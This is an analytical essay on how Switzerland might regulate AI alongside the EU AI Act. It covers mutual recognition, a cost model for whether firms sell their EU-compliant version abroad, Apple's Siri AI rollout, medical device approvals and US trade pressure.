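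Rules made in Switzerland can end up in EU law, as the Basel banking standards did. Central banks and regulators have met in Basel since the 1970s to agree on how much capital banks need, and the EU has written most of their standards into its own legislation. Switzerland's influence comes from having its own central bank and regulator take part in the meetings, not from hosting them. The Basel Committee also had decades to build its authority, and its members already supervised the banks concerned.

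A two-day summit in Geneva won't change the AI Act's rules for hiring software or lifts. It could still have some influence on general-purpose models, for which the EU has no harmonised standards yet. If governments and companies agreed there on how to test models for dangerous abilities, the EU's AI Office might well use the same methods. That would be more useful than a general declaration to Switzerland, which has no authority that supervises such models.

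### When the EU needs Switzerland

European companies, patients and scientists also lose when the EU shuts Switzerland out, but so far this has not made the Commission give way. In 2021 European device makers asked it to protect existing Swiss certificates, but it stopped recognising them. In February 2022 universities and research organisations across Europe started the Stick to Science campaign, which asked the EU to admit Switzerland and Britain to Horizon regardless of other disputes. Both countries regained access only after their political relations with the EU improved.

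The likely reason is that the losses on the EU side were small and spread over many people. Hospitals in the EU could usually find another supplier, and research groups could find another partner. They had less at stake than the Swiss manufacturers and universities.

The EU is more accommodating when it has no good substitute for a service from outside. EU banks rely on clearing houses in London, which stand between buyers and sellers of financial contracts and guarantee payment. The Commission wants this business to move to the EU, yet it has repeatedly extended its recognition of the London clearing houses, most recently until June 2028, because ending it suddenly could have disrupted financial markets. Electricity is the nearest Swiss equivalent. Power flows between Germany, France and Italy through the Swiss grid regardless of any treaty, so neighbouring grid operators have made technical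 agreements with their Swiss counterpart to keep the system stable. Switzerland has nevertheless remained outside the EU's electricity market.

In AI, Switzerland has little that the EU couldn't get elsewhere. Apertus is free to download, and the American companies with research offices in Zurich could serve European customers from any other city. Switzerland's best potential leverage is further back in the supply chain, where VAT, a company in eastern Switzerland, makes most of the vacuum valves used in chip manufacturing. But restricting exports of these valves would damage one of the country's most successful companies and invite much larger countermeasures.

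The next test will be the MRA's machinery chapter, which needs an update by 20 January 2027. If the EU agrees to the update in time, EU factories' need for Swiss machine tools may have helped, but the signed package would be at least as good an explanation.

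## How far can a small state diverge, and at what cost?

A country that can't change EU rules can still decide how closely to follow them at home. How much this decision matters depends partly on whether companies sell a different version of their products there. If a supplier sells the same AI system in Zurich as in the EU, people in Zurich get much of the EU's protection without a Swiss law, and a lighter Swiss law saves the supplier very little.

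### Which duties companies would apply everywhere

Siegmann and Anderljung examined which duties in the 2021 draft of the AI Act a company would apply worldwide once it had met them in the EU. Much depends on how early in development the company has to make a change. Training data is collected early, so if a company has to make its data more representative for the EU, keeping a version without the added data means training and maintaining a separate model. A notice telling people that they are talking to a chatbot is added at the very end, so the company can show it to users in Munich but not in Zurich.

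They thought the duties on accuracy, cybersecurity, robustness (coping with errors and unfamiliar situations) and documentation were reasonably likely to spread beyond the EU. A company that has made its system harder to attack has little reason to sell the weaker version elsewhere, and it can reuse a technical manual for almost nothing. Risk management would probably spread too, since most of the cost is in setting it up. They were less sure about human oversight, because a company may need more staff for it as it gains customers. They expected bans to have little effect abroad, because a company can keep a banned product out of the EU and still sell it elsewhere.

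The data duties could also have the opposite effect. The draft required developers to consider where people would use a system. If regulators read this as a demand for European training data, companies would have to build a separate model for Europe and could sell a different one everywhere else.

A late change to a product can be easy. Tesla once used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in the EU, to comply with new rules on driver assistance, and left its cars in other countries unchanged.

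### The decision as a formula

A firm that sells in the EU uses one version everywhere when applying the EU rule to its non-EU sales costs less than keeping two versions:

n × v < D

Here n is the number of customers outside the EU, v is the yearly cost of applying the rule to each of them, and D is the yearly cost of a second version. The cost v includes sales the firm loses because the EU version is more expensive or does less, minus any it gains because customers trust that version more. D covers duplicated programming and testing, a second set of documents, and checking which customers may have which version. The formula leaves out the cost of making the EU version because the firm pays it either way.

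In this example with invented numbers, a Zurich firm sells hiring software to 150 customers in the EU and 50 in Switzerland. It has spent CHF 300,000 on making the software comply with the AI Act. Extending the monitoring and oversight the Act requires to Swiss customers costs CHF 600 a year each, or CHF 30,000 for all 50. Maintaining a second version without these features would cost CHF 120,000 a year. The firm therefore sells its EU version in Switzerland, and would do so with up to 200 customers outside the EU.

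If the firm also has 400 customers in the United States, applying the EU rule to all 450 customers outside the EU would cost CHF 270,000 a year, so making a second, lighter version would save money. The firm would never have made one for 50 Swiss customers alone, but once it has a version for the American market, it can sell that in Switzerland too. Firms rarely make a version just for a small market, but they may still sell it something other than the EU version.

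A firm that sells the same kind of software only to 50 Swiss customers has no EU version to reuse. Complying voluntarily would cost it CHF 330,000 in the first year, or CHF 6,600 per customer, and it would comply only if its customers were willing to pay for it. If Switzerland copied the AI Act, this firm would have to pay the full amount. The exporter without American customers would pay nothing extra, apart from any Swiss paperwork.

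The real cost of a new quality management system could easily match an estimate that Siegmann and Anderljung cite from a study for the Commission: €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

### What companies have done so far

Apple provides the clearest recent case of a company treating Switzerland differently from the EU. In June 2026 it introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and announced that EU users would not get it on iPhones and iPads with that year's software. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest platforms, and says regulators rejected all its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. The missing features include a separate Siri app and new writing tools, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026). EU users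 could still use Siri AI on their Macs.

The block covered only the 27 EU countries, not Switzerland, according to an Apple spokesperson quoted in Swissinfo's *Swiss iPhone users to get access to Siri AI*. Swiss users would get a test version later in the year, at first only in English. Apple had also delayed AI features in the EU before. It released its first ones for Macs there in October 2024 but made iPhone users wait until the following April, as Android Authority's *Apple blesses its EU users with AI features* (2024) reports.

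Apple was in a dispute with the EU and had an interest in blaming the law, but whatever its motive, it kept two versions and gave Switzerland the non-EU one. This is only weak evidence against Siegmann and Anderljung, because they guessed in 2022 that companies would not choose to apply much of the DMA outside the EU. They also warned that suppliers might launch AI products late in the EU or not at all. The case does count against assuming that a small neighbour automatically gets what the EU gets.

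For general-purpose models, the best evidence is which companies signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. About 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM (Kroet, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, but Meta declined, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign.

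Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI make a commitment about EU law, and the European Commission offers them less paperwork and more legal certainty in return. Signing therefore doesn't show how they treat Swiss customers. The code's safety chapter probably still helps people in Switzerland who use the same models, but some signatories tested their models before the AI Act existed, so not all of the benefit is due to the EU.

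Companies can, however, turn off many labels on AI-generated content by country. About 190 organisations had signed a separate code on such labels by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Somebody would have to generate the same images in Zurich and Munich and compare their labels to find out whether this affects Switzerland.

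There is little evidence on Swiss firms. Ibrahim reports warnings from companies and experts about the high cost of complying with EU rules, but BAKOM's questionnaire on the AI Act drew too few answers to show how many exporters also use their EU version in Switzerland. The main part of the 2022 forecast, on high-risk systems, can't be tested properly until those rules start to apply in December 2027. Until then, the argument is strongest for duties that shape the model itself and weakest for features a company can switch off by location.

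### The state's options

| Option | Who pays | Protection for residents | Recognition at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the AI Act | Mainly firms that make or use AI only in Switzerland; taxpayers for supervision | Close to the EU's, if authorities enforce it | None, though copying doesn't secure any either |
| Reach similar results by other means | Domestic firms, but possibly less; exporters deal with two sets of rules | Depends on the chosen means | Little for data; more for products |
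| EU rules for exporters, lighter rules at home | Exporters, for their EU business | Lower, except where firms sell their EU version at home | EU acceptance of Swiss assessments of AI in products |
| Stricter rules on chosen points | Suppliers and Swiss users of AI, then their customers | Higher on those points, but some products may disappear | Little, unless the rules obstruct EU products |
| Accept approvals from several foreign regimes | Manufacturers for any extra checks; taxpayers for supervision | Depends on the weakest regime accepted | Possibly the MRA's device chapter |

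These options can be combined. Switzerland already uses different ones for data, machines and hiring software.

### Copying the text or the result

If Switzerland copied the AI Act, a job applicant in Zurich would have nearly the same legal rights as one in Munich. But enforcing those rights is expensive for a small country, because a regulator needs people who understand hiring software even if it supervises only a few suppliers. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the Commission expected the draft Act to require between one and 25 extra staff in each member state, an estimate that critics considered far too low.

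Swiss experience with medical devices suggests that the money for such staff isn't easy to find. Swissmedic has been using its reserves to pay for the extra supervision caused by the loss of EU recognition. A planned revision of the law on therapeutic products would introduce a supervision fee for medical devices, according to the Federal Office of Public Health. If the government charged a similar fee for AI, firms would pay for supervision as well as compliance.

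Switzerland could instead aim for the same result through different rules. Its data protection act does this, and the EU accepts it because an adequacy decision depends on the overall level of protection. For products under the MRA, the EU compares much more specific rules, so a lift maker could hardly offset a missing safety test with a better complaints procedure. Switzerland has the most freedom over hiring software, because it has no EU recognition to lose there.

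For example, parliament could require employers to check once a year whether their hiring software disadvantages certain groups, and give applicants a right to challenge the result. Switzerland would not need a CE mark or a register of providers for this. If employers could use the supplier's EU documents as part of the proof, those who buy EU-compliant software would have little extra work. The extra work would fall mainly on employers with software made only for the Swiss market, which is also more likely never to have been checked for bias. The planned Swiss bill could include such a rule, but it is unclear from the subjects announced so far whether it will.

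### One rule for exports and another at home

Switzerland in effect already has EU rules for exporters of hiring software and lighter rules for the domestic market. A job applicant in Basel gets the EU's protection only if the employer happens to buy a version made for the EU and uses it as intended.

The MRA's exceptions for hot water boilers and prepackaged goods are a model for extending this arrangement to products. In principle, a Swiss body could check the AI in an export lift against EU rules, while lifts for Swiss buildings followed lighter rules. The EU would have to agree, and it has little reason to offer Switzerland this choice for AI when it is seeking closer alignment. The Swiss-EU package would probably rule this out for machinery, because Swiss requirements would have to be equivalent to the EU's.

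Light rules at home can also become expensive for a start-up that later wants to export. If it trained its software on data that doesn't meet the EU's requirements, it may have to collect new data and retrain the model before it can sell there. Following the EU rules from the start would then have saved money. A firm that is sure it will never export, such as one that makes software for cantonal tax offices, doesn't have this problem.

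### Stricter rules on chosen points

Apple withheld a product from the EU, which has about 450 million people. A supplier that left Switzerland over a special Swiss rule would lose only nine million potential customers.

The association Swiss Medtech said in a statement reposted in Chemycal's *Switzerland Parliament takes bold steps* that more than 1,000 of about 5,000 foreign manufacturers of medical devices had stopped supplying Switzerland because they would not meet its additional requirements. The number calls for some caution because Swiss Medtech was campaigning for easier imports at the time and its earlier forecasts of shortages had been too pessimistic. But it fits the expected pattern, because a manufacturer with a few Swiss sales a year has little reason to pay for a Swiss representative.

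The government can make such rules cheaper to comply with without dropping them. In January 2025, it made permanent a temporary simplification of one requirement for diagnostic products that patients don't use themselves. According to the Federal Office of Public Health, it did so because the simpler version had worked well.

Stricter Swiss AI rules would work best if they applied to those who use AI systems in Switzerland. A bank can tell a loan applicant that AI helped with the decision, and its American supplier doesn't have to change anything. The bank also can't avoid the rule by choosing not to sell in Switzerland, as the supplier could. A rule requiring the supplier to retrain its model for Switzerland would be much more likely to make the supplier leave the Swiss market.

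### Accepting goods that are lawful in the EU

Switzerland can also widen its choice of products by accepting other countries' rules on its own market, as it does with EU-certified medical devices.

Since July 2010, a more general rule has allowed most goods that are lawful in the EU to be sold in Switzerland, even if they don't meet Swiss requirements. This is known as the Cassis de Dijon principle, after the liqueur in a 1979 case before the EU's Court of Justice. EU members owe each other this treatment, but Switzerland grants it without getting it in return. Exceptions include goods that need official approval, and food requires a permit.

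The Swiss government hoped the rule would lower prices, but early evaluations found little measurable effect. Retailers don't have to charge less when access becomes cheaper, and Swiss customers are used to paying more.

This openness limits Switzerland's ability to set its own requirements for AI in products. Switzerland could require an extra safety test for AI in toys, but toys lawful in the EU could normally still enter without it unless the government made an exception. Swiss manufacturers may also choose to follow EU rules at home so that they aren't worse off than foreign competitors, and the extra test might then apply to hardly anybody.

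### American medical devices

Parliament wants to go further and accept medical devices approved outside Europe. Damian Müller, a Liberal member of the Council of States, proposed this to secure supplies, and the National Council approved the motion on 28 November 2022, according to RAPS's *Switzerland eyes allowing FDA-approved medical devices onto its market*. The motion covers all non-European systems, but the government decided to begin with devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows on the market.

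The government has been cautious about this in order to protect patients. A working group found the American system comparable in some respects but different in others. One well-known difference is that the FDA clears many devices because they are sufficiently similar to one already on sale, often without new clinical trials.

In April 2025 the Swiss Federal Council therefore set conditions, described in *The Federal Council defines guidelines for expanding the supply of medical devices* (2025). Manufacturers would have to meet Swiss requirements, such as those on data protection or quality management, and have a plan for monitoring the device after sale. They might also have to supply clinical evidence. Private bodies would check all this in a simplified procedure that takes the FDA's work into account. Swiss Medtech wanted something simpler, and pointed to Australia and Israel as countries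 that accept both American and EU approvals without an elaborate system.

Progress has been slow, and the purpose has changed. Parliament wanted simpler authorisation of medical devices for Swiss patients, but the government included it in its draft mandate for trade talks with the United States, as Swissinfo reported. In June 2026 the government told Washington that it intended to change the relevant ordinances by the third quarter of 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Declaration by Switzerland* (2026) makes this change conditional on the United States keeping to the agreed tariffs, and states that the declaration isn't legally binding. It doesn't mention the conditions of April 2025, so it is unclear whether the private checks will survive in full.

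The new route will probably help small manufacturers more than the largest ones. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, device companies tend to develop one product that meets both EU and American requirements, because repeating clinical studies is expensive. Those companies already have an EU certificate, which Switzerland accepts. The route would mainly help manufacturers that sell in the United States but find an EU certificate too expensive, including some makers of the niche products that hospitals have had trouble getting. Even they may stay away if they still need a Swiss representative.

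Accepting American devices could also strain relations with the EU. Swissmedic's *Protokoll 22. Roundtable Medizintechnik* (2026) lists the acceptance of American products and another revision of EU device law as important challenges, and says that Switzerland also wants to keep its law equivalent to the EU's. The EU could object that a country which admits devices under another standard no longer has equivalent rules. Switzerland could reply that these devices would stay in Switzerland and that its exports would still meet EU rules. Liechtenstein already lets goods onto its market under either EEA or Swiss rules, which suggests that the EU can accept such an arrangement if authorities stop non-compliant goods from crossing the border. But Liechtenstein is tiny and belongs to the EEA, and the EU may be less willing to accept the same from Switzerland.

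### Copying early or waiting

Waiting looks sensible because the EU has changed its timetable and is still changing its laws on AI and medical devices. In May 2026 Germany's Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the state governments, took a position on a Commission proposal to simplify the device regulations. The proposal would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws, so if Switzerland copied the AI rules for devices early, it might soon have to rewrite them.

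Some Swiss experts think the EU's AI Act wasn't ready. Ibrahim quotes Marcel Salathé of EPFL, who called it "a premature sea of vagueness". European companies, including Airbus and Lufthansa, which owns Swiss International Air Lines, had also asked the EU to suspend the act for two years.

But waiting also harms people, mostly those who don't sell AI. A better law in 2030 would not help an applicant whom biased software rejected in 2027. The Swiss lawyer David Vasella, who considers some of the EU's simplifications justified, told Ibrahim that delaying the rules for high-risk AI is dangerous for people in Switzerland too, because harmful applications will keep developing quickly.

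How long Switzerland can safely wait also depends on the kind of law it needs. For machinery and medical devices, the government can act fairly quickly by ordinance. It can wait for the EU to finish its rules and copy them shortly before they apply, since copying them two years earlier wouldn't secure recognition either.

New duties for employers and banks require an act of parliament and possibly a referendum. The revised data protection act took almost six years, so if parliament waits for several years of EU experience before it starts legislating, job and loan applicants could go without protection until the middle of the 2030s. Switzerland has little reason to wait for the EU's exact text, since no EU recognition depends on these duties. It could begin with a duty to tell people when AI helped make a decision about them, which would remain useful even if the EU changes its technical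 requirements.

### Pressure from Washington

The United States has become a second source of pressure on Swiss rules. On 14 November 2025 the two governments signed a joint statement in which the United States agreed to limit tariffs on Swiss goods to 15%, after announcing 39%. In return, Switzerland promised to lower tariffs on some American products, make it easier to transfer personal data to the United States, and not impose a digital services tax, a tax on the revenue of large online companies.

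Switzerland's promise not to impose a digital services tax required no immediate change because it had no such tax. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Ramps Up Digital Services Tax Fight Through Fresh Trade Deals* (2025), Switzerland and Liechtenstein said they "intend to continue to refrain" from imposing one, and Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala made similar pledges that week. But if American AI companies later earned large profits in Switzerland and paid little tax there, a digital services tax would be an obvious response, and imposing it would break the promise. Washington may well also object to the Swiss bill that would make technology companies pay for journalism. The bill is not a tax, but American companies would pay most of the money.

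The promise on data is harder to keep, because Switzerland can ease transfers only as far as its adequacy decision allows.

Switzerland has continued to make concessions even though the US terms keep changing. In March 2026 Washington opened two investigations into Swiss trade, one on industrial overcapacity and the other on imports made with forced labour. In *US additional tariffs* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council strongly rejects the forced-labour accusations. In May an American trade court ruled that the temporary 10% global tariffs were unjustified, but the Swiss economics ministry said the ruling would not affect its negotiations, according to Swissinfo's *Bern sticks with Swiss‑US trade talks despite court ruling on tariffs*.

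The declaration on medical devices followed in June and also covered passenger cars, public procurement and American conformity assessment bodies. Spiegelman (2026) reported that Switzerland was pressing Washington to keep its side of the deal while American officials were replacing the tariffs the deal was based on. The Swiss Federal Council's *US tariffs* (2026) presents the declaration as a way to give exporters more certainty.

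In November the American trade representative proposed tariffs of up to 15% on Swiss goods, compared with the current general rate of 12.5%. Le News' *America to raise tariffs on Swiss imports to 15%* (2026) reports complaints about the value of the franc, tax incentives for the pharmaceutical industry and cheaper electricity for steelmakers, none of which concerns digital rules. The Swiss government assumes that the proposal is consistent with the joint statement. Swiss exporters would face the same rate as their EU competitors, so Switzerland's concessions would at best have secured equal treatment.

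The United States has put pressure on the EU over AI more openly than on Switzerland. Ibrahim reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made a deal on steel and aluminium conditional on looser technology rules. Bertuzzi reports that the American government also accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code for general-purpose models. If the EU gives way, Switzerland will have less EU law to follow. If it doesn't, a Swiss law that resembles the AI Act could attract the same complaints, and Switzerland would have less leverage to resist them because its market is much smaller.

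The promise about assessment bodies could cause trouble sooner. Switzerland intends to treat American bodies no less favourably than its own. If it lets Swiss bodies assess the AI in lifts or medical devices, an American body could ask for the same right. Switzerland could grant this for products sold at home, but the EU would have to accept the certificates for products exported there. Switzerland might have to choose between disappointing the United States and giving the EU a new reason to refuse recognition.
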